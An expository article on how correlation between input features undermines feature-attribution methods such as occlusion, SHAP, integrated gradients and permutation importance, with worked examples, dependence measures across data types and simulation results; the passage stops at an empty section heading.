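# How correlation between input features affects the reliability of attribution methods in tables, images and other data

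## What attribution methods measure and how correlation interferes

Feature attribution methods score each input of a machine learning model by how much it contributed to a prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists among their uses checking models and data for faults, finding new associations for science, and working out what to change, such as a loan applicant's salary, to get a different outcome. It also notes that most attribution methods assume, explicitly or implicitly, that the inputs vary independently. Real inputs are seldom independent. For example, older people tend to earn more, and neighbouring pixels tend to share a colour. Such correlations make the scores harder to compute and interpret.

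### Features, outputs and scores

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether applicants will repay. Its records have one row per past borrower and three columns, which give income, years in the present job, and existing debt. Each column is a feature, meaning one input to the model. In a photograph the features would be pixels, and in a sentence they would be words. The outcome the bank wants to predict, repayment, is the target. A learning algorithm fits a function f, the model, to the records. For a new applicant x, the model's output f(x) is a number, here a credit score. An attribution for that applicant is three numbers, one for each column.

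Suppose the function is

f(x) = 2 · income + 1 · job years − 3 · debt

and the bank measures every column in standard deviations from its average, so that an average applicant has zeros throughout and scores 0. Someone with an income of 1, job years of 2 and a debt of 1 scores 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Few people would object to the attribution (2, 2, −3). A neural network or an ensemble of decision trees does not come apart into terms like this, and attribution methods are attempts to get comparable numbers out of it anyway. They fall into two large families.

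### Masking methods

Masking means replacing a feature's value in order to see how the prediction changes without it. The replacement comes from a baseline x′, a reference input against which the method compares the real one. In its simplest form the score of feature i is

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

If the bank sets the applicant's income to the average, the output drops from 1 to −1, so income scores 2. For images, this procedure is called occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus moved a grey square across a picture and observed the classifier's output to test whether it depended on the object or its surroundings.

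Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, shuffles one column among the rows of a table and records how much the model's error rises. This gives each column one global score, whereas occlusion gives a local score for a single input. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) derives the expected score in the simplest case, a linear model fitted by least squares. The average rise in squared error is twice the squared weight times the variance of the column. The three columns of the loan model would get 8, 2 and 18, which ranks debt first but no longer shows the signs of the weights.

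*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which masks several features at a time. LIME generates altered copies of the input, with words missing or patches of the image greyed out, and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

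SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The method starts with every feature unknown, reveals them one by one, and credits each with the resulting change in expected output. That change depends on which features were revealed earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. Three columns have six orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so software usually estimates the average from a sample. Computing the expected output also requires a rule for filling in the unknown features. Lundberg and Lee's usual approximation draws their values from the data without regard to the known features (marginal replacement), but one can also draw values that are plausible given the known features (conditional replacement). On a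 linear model, marginal replacement gives each feature a score equal to its weight times its distance from the mean, and the applicant's scores are again (2, 2, −3).

### Gradient methods

The gradient gives a slope for each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The loan model's slopes are 2, 1 and −3 for every applicant.

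Slopes and contributions can rank features in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a saver whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The second investment has the larger slope, since an extra dollar there adds 10 dollars to the final capital rather than 1.05. But if the saver puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. Multiplying each slope by the value of its feature, a method known as input times gradient, gives these contributions.

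On curved functions this is not enough. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function of one feature that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so input times gradient gives the feature nothing, even though the output would be 0 at the baseline and is 1 now. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

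aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature's score is 1.

*SmoothGrad* addresses a different problem. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that an image network's gradients can change sharply between two pictures that look identical to people. Their method adds random noise to many copies of a picture and averages the resulting gradients. The maps changed little beyond about 50 copies.

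### Baselines and completeness

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline, since object recognition networks give it a nearly neutral prediction. A pixel that is already black matches the baseline, so it scores zero however the network uses it. Smilkov and colleagues note the same effect in input times gradient: if black has the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background never highlights the ball. Zero may also be a poor baseline in a table, since an income of zero, for example, is hardly neutral. Analysts therefore often use the average row as the baseline, or use a sample of real rows as baselines and average the resulting scores.

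Integrated gradients and Shapley values both obey the completeness rule, by which the scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

a₁ + a₂ + … = f(x) − f(x′)

When the baseline is a sample of rows, the average output over the sample replaces f(x′). Occlusion breaks the rule when features interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example in which f is the product of two features, both equal to 1, and the baseline is (0, 0). Masking either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1, and the total of 2 exceeds the actual change of 1. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each feature one half. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, integrated gradients gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second. Both splits satisfy the rule because it fixes only the total, so a method can satisfy it and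 still give misleading individual scores.

Most of this trouble disappears with linear models. Ancona and colleagues proved that, with a baseline of zero, occlusion, input times gradient and integrated gradients give the same attributions for these models.

### What correlation does to the scores

Two features are correlated when they tend to rise together, or when one tends to fall as the other rises. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the relationship follows a straight line. Dependence is broader and includes any relationship in which some features provide information about others. For example, if debt is low among the young and the old but high in middle age, the correlation between age and debt can be close to zero even though debt depends strongly on age.

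Masking one of several dependent features tends to produce an off-distribution input, one whose combination of values is very unlikely in the data the model learned from. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats examples from earlier work in which shuffling a column can create retired children or people who finished high school before they were born. Hooker and Mentch point out that shuffling a pregnancy column would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data provide no evidence about such rows, so the model's output for them depends on how the learning algorithm happens to extrapolate, and that output still goes into the attribution score.

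Gradients have a related weakness, because a gradient measures how the output changes when one feature changes and the features correlated with it stay fixed. If two columns always hold identical values, a linear model with weights 2 and 0 makes the same predictions as one with weights 1 and 1, so the data cannot determine which gradients are right.

### Three questions that correlation pulls apart

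Even with perfect replacement values and well-determined slopes, correlation would leave a difficulty, because "how important is this feature?" can mean at least three things:

- What does the model's function do with the feature?
- What information does the feature carry about the prediction?
- Is the feature related to the target?

A rejected applicant who wants to know how the bank's formula treated her is asking about the function. An auditor may care more about information, such as whether scores still vary with a sensitive column that the bank deleted. A medical researcher who uses a model to look for causes of disease wants to know about the target rather than the model.

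The possible meanings of an attribution agree when the loan model's three columns are independent and repayment really depends on all of them in the proportions the model uses. The function gives income a weight of 2, learning that an applicant's income is one standard deviation above average raises the expected score by 2, and higher earners do repay more reliably. This agreement depends on the linear form as well as on independence. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the counterexample of two independent coin flips and a target that equals 1 when they differ. Neither flip alone is related to the target, but together they determine it.

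Now suppose high earners carry larger mortgages, so that income and debt have a correlation of two thirds, while the function stays the same. An applicant one standard deviation higher in income will on average be two thirds of a standard deviation higher in debt, so the expected change in score is 2 − 3 × ⅔ = 0. Income alone no longer helps predict the score, although its weight is still 2. At a correlation of 0.8 the expected change is −0.4, so high earners get lower scores on average even though the model gives income a positive weight. A positive attribution for income would correctly reflect the formula, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the bank favours well-paid applicants.

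Attribution methods can also give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in a health survey, from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not among the inputs. Shapley values with marginal replacement gave it zero credit, but those with conditional replacement gave it some, because it correlates with features that the model does use. Both results are valid, because the model ignores body mass index but a person's body mass index still helps predict the model's output.

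A feature can receive a positive importance score even when it is unrelated to the target. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which two features are exact copies, the target is unrelated to both, and the function is f = x₁ − x₂. Because the features are equal, the output is always zero on real data. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3, so x₁ gets an importance of 2. No sensible training procedure would produce that function, but well-trained models do put weight on features unrelated to the target, called suppressors, when those features cancel noise in others. Ewald and colleagues also distinguish between asking whether a biomarker is associated with a disease at all and asking whether it adds information once the other biomarkers are known. A doctor cannot answer both questions with a single importance score.

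People often take a high attribution score as a sign that the feature is informative about the target. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with networks that tell cats from dogs. Some networks were trained on photographs where a translucent watermark covered 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, others with the mark on half of each, and others with no marks. The networks for which the mark was a clue did use it. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, once the mark no longer favoured dogs. But all five attribution methods gave the marked area high scores for every network, whether or not the mark had been a clue in training. The presence of a mark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the scores for that area, while its value as a clue during training explained at most 3%. Clark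 and colleagues conclude that conspicuous edges drive the scores. This is strong evidence against taking high scores as a sign of informative features in image networks, but it may not carry over to tables, which have no edges.

Anyone who produces or judges an attribution therefore has to measure how strongly the features depend on each other and decide which question the scores should answer. They then have to choose between masking and slopes, choose replacement values or a baseline, and decide whether a feature that only cancels noise deserves credit. Once they have a ranking, they can check whether it holds up when the model is retrained, and whether removing the top features reduces the model's performance as much as it should (a removal test). The method itself also needs testing on data of the right kind with a known answer.

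## Measuring how strongly features depend on each other in images, text, time series and tables

Most analysts begin with a correlation matrix, which lists the correlation coefficient of every pair of features. A table with d columns has d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so the bank's three columns give 3 coefficients, 11 columns give 55, and 561 columns give 157,080. The matrix is quick to compute, but it measures only straight-line relationships between two features at a time.

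The limit to pairs can hide a complete dependence. Suppose ten columns hold a household's spending in ten categories, the ten are independent with the same variance σ², and an eleventh column holds the total. The covariance of the total with any one category is σ², and the standard deviation of the total is √10 · σ, so their correlation is

σ² / (σ · √10 σ) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32

No two features in this table have a correlation above 0.5, yet the ten categories determine the total exactly, and each category can be calculated from the total and the other nine.

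### Predicting each feature from the rest

A linear regression that predicts one feature from all the others will find such a group. Its R² is the share of the feature's variance that the prediction accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In the spending table, R² is 1 for all eleven columns.

Statisticians often convert R² into the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²). In a linear model, a feature's dependence on the others multiplies the variance of its estimated weight by this factor. The factor is 2 when R² is 0.5, 10 when R² is 0.9, and infinite when R² is 1. Many analysts treat a factor of 5 or 10 as a warning sign.

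Computing the factor for every column is useful because the same relationship can give one column a high factor and another a moderate one. If someone records total spending with an error whose variance equals that of one category, the total has an R² of 10/11 and a factor of 11, while each category has an R² of only 0.5 and a factor of 2.

R² does not identify which other features a feature depends on. It also rises by chance when a table has many columns and few rows. With 1,000 rows, a regression on 560 columns of noise would fit another column with an R² of about 0.56, so it is safer to compute R² on rows that were not used to fit the regression. A linear regression can also miss curved relationships, but a more flexible model, such as an ensemble of decision trees, can replace it. The variance inflation factor concerns the weights of a linear model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026)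 point out in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it does not detect unstable feature rankings, which also occur in tree ensembles that have no such weights.

### Counting principal components

Principal component analysis replaces a table's columns with the same number of new ones, called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the original columns, and no two components are correlated. The first component has the largest possible variance, the second has the largest possible share of what remains, and so on. If the first 5 of 100 components hold 95% of the variance, the 100 original columns are mostly redundant.

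This count works well when many columns follow a few common causes, but it can miss a single exact relationship. In the spending table, with every column rescaled to a variance of 1, the first component has a variance of 2, the next nine have 1 each, and the last has 0. Ten of the eleven components are needed to reach 95% of the total, so the columns look almost independent. Only the last component's zero variance shows that one column is redundant, so it is useful to check the smallest components as well as the largest. The count also depends on units. If an analyst leaves income in dollars and job tenure in years, income will account for nearly all the variance.

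None of these linear measures detects the dependence between the coordinates of points on a circle. Suppose a cyclist rides at a steady speed around a circular track, and two columns record the east–west and north–south positions. Knowing one position narrows the other to at most two values, yet the columns have a correlation of zero, a linear R² of zero, and two principal components of equal variance.

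### Mutual information

Mutual information covers relationships of any shape, and it also works for categories such as words. It is the average number of bits by which knowing one feature reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that the two values occur together, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. The result is zero only if the features are independent. For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the result equals −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which is 0.08 bits at a correlation of 0.32 and 1.2 bits at 0.9.

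Analysts usually compute mutual information for pairs of variables, so it can miss dependence among larger groups, just as the correlation matrix does. In the earlier example of two coin flips and a target that equals 1 when they differ, every pair among the three has zero mutual information. Mutual information is also hard to estimate. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs, and most of them will be missing from any sample of text.

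### Images

Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, measured how pixels vary together in greyscale images from STL-10, a standard set of 96 by 96 pixel photographs. The covariance was highest between adjacent pixels and fell with distance. The decline was almost the same in every direction and at every position in the picture, so a single curve of covariance against distance summarises more than 42 million pairs of pixels.

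*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) explains the curve using earlier work by Ruderman. Pixels in the same object are correlated to a nearly uniform degree, pixels in different objects are uncorrelated, and two pixels are less likely to share an object the further apart they are. Measurements in *Natural images from the birthplace of the human eye* (2011) fit this account. In 23 photographs of one patch of grass and scrub, taken from different distances, the correlation between pixels fell to zero by the time they were 256 pixels apart. It fell faster in the photographs taken from further away, where each plant covers fewer pixels.

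Randono also split the pictures into waves of different frequencies, which were almost uncorrelated and so behave much like principal components. The variance of a wave fell roughly with the cube of its frequency, so broad areas of light and dark hold most of the variance, and a few components account for much of it.

Pairwise measures also miss less in images than in the spending table. Petrov and Zhaoping (2003) used mutual information to estimate how much of the brightness information in natural images is redundant. Correlations between two pixels accounted for a redundancy of 50%, and correlations among three pixels added only 4%.

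### Text, time series and genetic variants

In text, the features are the words or characters at each position. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) reports that the mutual information between two symbols falls roughly as a power law of the distance between them in English and French text, in music by Bach and in the human genome. Under a power law, the dependence shrinks by the same factor each time the distance doubles, so it extends much further than under exponential decay, where it shrinks by the same factor with each additional step.

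There is some dispute about the measurement. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) found that when the symbols are words rather than characters, the measured mutual information levels off after only two or three points on the graph. The paper describes long-range dependence in text as real but questions whether this method measures it properly. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) avoided much of the sampling problem by replacing words with the small set of parts of speech, such as noun and verb. A power law again fitted better than an exponential, with a misfit of 0.26 against 0.98. This is good evidence that grammar links distant positions, but it doesn't measure how well the surrounding words predict a particular missing word.

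For time series, the standard measure is autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with a copy of itself shifted by some number of steps. In the simplest model, each reading equals ρ times the previous one plus independent noise, and readings k steps apart have a correlation of ρᵏ. If ρ is 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours, 0.35 at ten steps and 0.12 at twenty. The two neighbours of a reading predict it with an R² of 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²), which is 0.90 here, and readings further away do not improve the prediction. These figures also depend on the recording rate. Recording the same process twice as often raises the correlation between neighbours from 0.9 to 0.95.

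Genetic variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass from parent to child together, so they are correlated across people. Geneticists call this linkage disequilibrium and usually measure it with r², the squared correlation between two variants. Before fitting a model, they often prune the variants, removing some of those that are strongly correlated with others. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, pruned data from 217 people in a study of Parkinson's disease, using a threshold of r² = 0.2. Of the 1,654 variants that remained, 102 (6.2%) still had an r² above 0.5 with at least one other variant. The mean r² between variants within 500,000 DNA letters of each other was 0.318, equivalent to a correlation of 0.56. This mean should be treated with caution because it is hard to reconcile with a threshold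 of 0.2, but the strongly correlated variants that remained show that pruning does not make variants independent.

### Are tables weakly correlated?

Researchers often assume that this dependence is weaker in tables. For example, *Homological Convolutional Neural Networks* (Briola and Bartolucci, 2023) states that correlation among a table's features is weaker than the spatial and semantic relationships in images and language.

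The most direct test comes from research on detecting unusual inputs. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) compared images and tables by their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data can vary independently. The cyclist example has two columns but an intrinsic dimension of one. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each data point and its nearest neighbours, then divided it by the number of features. Strong dependence gives a ratio near 0, and independent features give a ratio near 1. The ratio also reflects curved relationships and dependence among groups of features, which a correlation matrix can miss.

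| Data | Features | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 15 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 11 | 0.004 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 7 | 0.002 |
| Satellite (table) | 36 | 15 | 0.417 |
| Magicgamma (table) | 10 | 7 | 0.700 |
| Waveform (table) | 21 | 17 | 0.810 |

The gap is large, but part of it comes from the number of features. A ten-column table with an intrinsic dimension of at least one has a ratio of at least 0.1, about 25 times the ratio for CIFAR-10. Doubling the width and height of every photograph would also cut the ratio to a quarter without changing what the photographs show. The estimates are also rough. A second estimator gave an intrinsic dimension of 26 instead of 11 for CIFAR-10, and 9 instead of 15 for the satellite table. In simulations with 50 features, both estimators underestimated the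 intrinsic dimension even when the features were independent.

The ratio also depends on how the data is represented. Kim and colleagues estimated a dimension of 23 for CIFAR-10 images after a neural network converted them into 512 features, which raises the ratio from 0.004 to 0.045.

Tables also differ greatly from one another. Kim and colleagues give the distribution of ratios for 28 of their 47 tables, with 43% below 0.2 and 82% below 0.5. These 28 are not a representative sample, because they are the tables on which the researchers' own detector finished third or worse. But even if all the other tables had high ratios, at least 12 of the 47 (26%) would be below 0.2 and at least 23 (49%) below 0.5. A survey of 77 public tables by Caraker and colleagues is consistent with this, as 92% contained at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. However, a wide table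 has thousands of pairs, so one strongly correlated pair is weak evidence about the rest.

Tables therefore seem to have weaker dependence between features than images do, on average. But it is unsafe to assume weak dependence in any particular table, because strong dependence is common and may involve only some of the columns.

### Four kinds of table

Some tables have uncorrelated columns because someone transformed the original features to remove the correlation. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) uses a table of credit card transactions with 30 columns: the time, the amount, and 28 principal components of the original transaction details. Every pair of components has a correlation of zero in the data from which the components were calculated. The components may still depend on each other nonlinearly, and they may correlate with the time or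 the amount, which were not transformed this way. Principal components also lose the meaning of the original features, as Caraker and colleagues note, so a cardholder could not tell from a high attribution score for the fourteenth component what looked suspicious.

The Human Activity Recognition table, which Haug and colleagues also used, is close to the opposite case. It has 10,299 rows and 561 columns, all from an accelerometer and a gyroscope that people wore at the waist during six activities. The columns summarize the few time series these two sensors produce, so hundreds of them describe the same movements and depend on each other. Some of these summaries are related exactly. For instance, the mean of the squared signal equals the square of its mean plus the square of its standard deviation. That relationship is nonlinear, so a linear R² may understate it.

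The wine quality dataset is a more typical table, with 11 chemical measurements per wine. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, computed its covariance matrix to simulate similar data. Several relationships between the measurements follow from chemistry. Free sulphur dioxide is part of total sulphur dioxide, and a wine's density rises with its sugar and falls with its alcohol. Sugar and alcohol together would therefore predict density better than either alone. Other columns, such as chlorides, are not linked to another column by a comparable definition.

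The fourth kind arises when analysts prepare categories for a model. One-hot encoding replaces a column such as occupation with one column per occupation, with a 1 for the person's own and 0 for the rest. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) reports that this turns 8 categorical columns of the Adult census table into 100, and 13 columns of a German credit table into 54. The new columns made from one original column always add up to 1, so each has an R² of 1 given the others. Yet with k equally common categories, the correlation between any two of them is only −1/(k − 1), or −0.2 for six categories. Analysts often drop one of the columns to remove the exact relationship, but in the six-category case the remaining five still have an R² of 0.4 each. Changing a single column could give a person two occupations or none, so Hameed and colleagues rank and change all the columns made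 from one original column as a single feature.

### Strength, layout, number and units

The strength of dependence between features does not cleanly separate images from tables. In a table, the other columns can completely determine a one-hot column or a total, which is the strongest possible dependence, while the components of the fraud table have no linear dependence. Dependence varies less among photographs, because nearly every pixel has neighbours that resemble it.

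Images and tables differ most clearly in where the dependent features are. Dependence between pixels in a photograph is local and smooth, so anyone can guess which pixels carry the same information as a given one. The analyst of a table has to find the dependent columns, which form irregular groups. *A Survey on Deep Tabular Learning* (2024) notes that the relative positions of columns carry no meaning, so correlated columns such as density and alcohol can be at opposite ends of the wine table.

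Correlation, R² and intrinsic dimension do not depend on where pixels sit in an image, so rearranging the pixels of every photograph in the same way would leave their values unchanged. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) found that randomising pixels hurts convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels, and argues that it should not affect a plain network that treats all inputs alike. Attribution methods that blur or mask square patches also rely on pixel layout.

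The number of features mainly affects how much an analyst can check. Most of the tables that Kim and colleagues used have fewer than 100 columns, so one person can read the correlation matrix and fit a regression for each column. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 features and 4.7 million pairs, which is too many to check this way. A table such as Human Activity Recognition has the same problem on a smaller scale, and its correlations can't be summarised in a single curve as those in a set of photographs can.

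Pixels share one scale, and Randono found that their mean and standard deviation hardly varied across the picture, whereas table columns mix euros, years and categories. Converting euros to cents leaves every correlation and variance inflation factor unchanged, but it alters the principal components and the distances between rows. An analyst should therefore put the columns of a table on a common scale before counting components, and expect the choice of scale to affect any method that adds noise or searches for similar rows.

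## Masking a feature when other features reveal it

When features depend on each other, masking one can give a misleading attribution for two reasons. The masked input may be off-distribution, so the output reflects how the model extrapolates. Other features may also carry the same information, so the output barely changes even though the model relies on that information.

### How far masking moves an input

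Take two features that each follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that have a correlation of ρ. An input has the value 1.5 for both. An analyst masks the second feature by setting it to its mean, which gives the point (1.5, 0). Neither value is unusual on its own. To judge the combination, statisticians use the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean while allowing for correlation:

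D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

At the masked point, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean, D², is 2.25/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. If the features are jointly normal, the share of real points at least that far from the mean is e^(−D²/2).

| Correlation ρ | D² of the masked point | Real points at least as far out as the masked point (1.5, 0) | Real points at least as far out as the original point (1.5, 1.5) |
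|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 31% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 4% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 23.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | 32% |

Masking makes the input more typical when the correlation is 0.2, but at 0.95 it turns a common input into one that would almost certainly not appear in a table of 2,000 rows. Shuffling the second column instead of setting it to the mean has a similar effect. The average D² of the shuffled rows is 2/(1 − ρ²), which is 20.5 at a correlation of 0.95, compared with 2 for real rows.

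Shuffling relies on the assumption that every shuffled row could occur in the real data (*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, 2026). Otherwise, a model that predicts well on real data may predict poorly on shuffled data. Conditional replacement does not need this assumption. The two normally distributed features satisfy it in theory, because no combination of their values is impossible, but this is little help when the training sample has no rows close to the shuffled ones.

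In other tables the condition does not hold at all. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from gamma-ray astronomy, where telescopes photograph brief flashes of light in the atmosphere. Three columns give a flash's brightness, width and length, and a fourth gives the logarithm of the brightness divided by the product of the width and length. Shuffling any one of these columns creates records whose values no longer fit that formula.

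### When the output barely moves

Suppose a fraud model reads two columns that always agree, and it raises an alarm if either contains a warning. When both contain a warning, masking only one leaves the alarm on, so each column scores 0, even though masking both would turn the alarm off.

The same effect occurs to a lesser degree when a model divides its weight among correlated features. Suppose ten columns are near-copies of one standard normal measurement and a linear model gives each a weight of 0.1. Shuffling one column raises the squared error by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. Shuffling all ten in the same order raises it by 2. The ten separate scores add up to 0.2, a tenth of the score for the group. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites Efron, who found low importance scores in a study of gene activity in prostate cancer because different combinations of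 genes supported the same prediction.

*Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026) repeats the common warning that shuffling one of two collinear features may raise a model's error only slightly, because the model can get similar information from the other. This holds only if the model already uses the other feature, since the model's weights do not change during the shuffle. If a model puts all its weight on one of two near-identical columns, shuffling that column raises the error as much as it would if the other column did not exist, and shuffling the other column has no effect.

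### A simulation with a known answer

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an expanded version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, tested permutation importance on data where the correct ranking is known. They generated the target from ten features:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. In one version of the data all the features were independent, and in the other x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of about 0.9. For each version, the researchers generated 2,000 rows and trained a linear model, a neural network with 20 hidden units, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random samples of the rows. They then shuffled each column in turn, ranked the features by the resulting rise in error, and averaged the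 ranks over 50 repetitions.

With independent features, all three learners gave the correct ranking. When x₁ and x₂ were correlated, the random forest and the neural network ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same weight. They often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉ as well, which has a larger weight. The linear model's ranking did not change.

The linear model avoided this problem for two reasons. First, its permutation scores depend only on each feature's weight and variance, so correlation can affect them only through errors in the estimated weights. The correlation roughly doubles the standard errors of the weights for x₁ and x₂, but they stay below 0.02 because there are so many rows and so little noise. Second, the model had the same linear form as the true relationship, so its predictions stay accurate outside the narrow strip of data it was fitted to.

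More data only partly solves the problem. Hooker and colleagues repeated the experiment with weights of 0.8 for x₁ and x₂, correlations from 0 to 0.9, and samples of 100 to 5,000 rows. With features ranked from least to most important, the pair's average rank should have been 4. In small samples, even weak correlation inflated it. Larger samples removed the effect of weak correlation, but at strong correlations the average rank stayed at 5 or higher.

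### Why the other learners went wrong

A decision tree divides the data into boxes and predicts the average target of the training rows in each box. Hooker and colleagues examined forests trained on two features with a correlation of 0.9, of which only x₁ affects the target. The training rows lie along a diagonal, leaving the corners almost empty. Suppose the target equals x₁, and shuffling changes x₂ from 0.1 to 0.9 in a row where x₁ is 0.1. The correct prediction is still 0.1, but no training rows are nearby, so each tree uses a box that stretches into the corner from one end of the diagonal. Some trees predict about 0.1 and others about 0.9. If half the trees predict each value, the forest predicts 0.5, and x₂ gets credit for the change even though it does not affect the target.

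Another reason x₁ and x₂ both rose in the ten-feature simulation, where they matter equally, is that trees split more often on correlated features. Because x₁ and x₂ are positively correlated, rows that are one unit higher in x₁ are about 1.9 higher in the target on average, so x₁ looks more useful than x₁₀, whose weight is 1.5. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) showed this preference in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, using twelve features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with each other. When several features were available for the first split, trees split on a correlated feature with a weight of zero more often than on uncorrelated features with a weight of −5.

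When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 neural networks on the two-feature problem, the outputs varied from network to network much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal. This variation adds error to predictions on the shuffled data, which raises the importance scores.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with other software, and only the random forest inflated the pair's importance. Their neural network had a mean squared error of about 0.01 on new data, which is as low as the noise allows, while the forest's was 0.12. The network had probably learned something close to the true linear function, which would let it extrapolate well. The inflation therefore depends on the fitted model and should not be expected from every neural network.

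### A linear model that extrapolated badly

Shuffling a feature can cause large errors in linear regression once the model includes products of features. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with all pairwise products to the Boston Housing table, which has 506 rows, 13 features, and house values in thousands of dollars. The model explained 92% of the variance in the test data. But shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is 84, so the shuffled predictions were much worse than guessing the average value for every house.

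Shapley values with marginal replacement had the same problem. In thousands of dollars, one house was worth 8.8 and the model predicted 6.0, yet its property tax rate received a score of 448. The calculation used masked inputs for which the model predicted values as low as −1,000.

The random forest was the least affected of the three models on this table, although it was the worst in the simulation. A forest predicts averages of values from its training data, so its errors stay within the range of those values, while a product of two features has no such limit.

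### Permuting among similar rows

Strobl and colleagues proposed shuffling a feature only among rows that resemble each other:

1. Find the features that depend strongly on the one of interest.
2. Divide the rows into groups with similar values of those features.
3. Shuffle the feature of interest within each group.
4. Measure how much the model's error rises.

In their version for random forests, the groups come from the split points of each tree. The method works well when the grouping depends on one or two features. Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that when it depends on many, the groups must be wide to contain enough rows, which brings extrapolation back.

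Borgonovo and colleagues avoid groups by shuffling residuals. They predict the feature from all the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the rows, and add each shuffled error to the row's own prediction. Because this alone can create values outside the feature's range, they first convert each column to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert the results back. They proved that the new rows have the same joint distribution as the real ones if the dependence is a Gaussian copula, meaning that the converted columns are jointly normal. Real tables may not meet that condition. On the housing data, ZN's importance fell from 220 to 0.72 and that of the crime rate from 95 to 0.65, which left property tax and highway access as the most important features.

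The analyst can also choose which relationships to preserve. *xplainfi* (2026), the paper on an R package, describes relative feature importance, where replacement values depend on a chosen set of features. An empty set gives ordinary permutation, and a set of all the other features gives the fully conditional version. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe a similar setting, the threshold for counting a feature as related, which moves the score between these two extremes.

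### Dropping the feature and refitting

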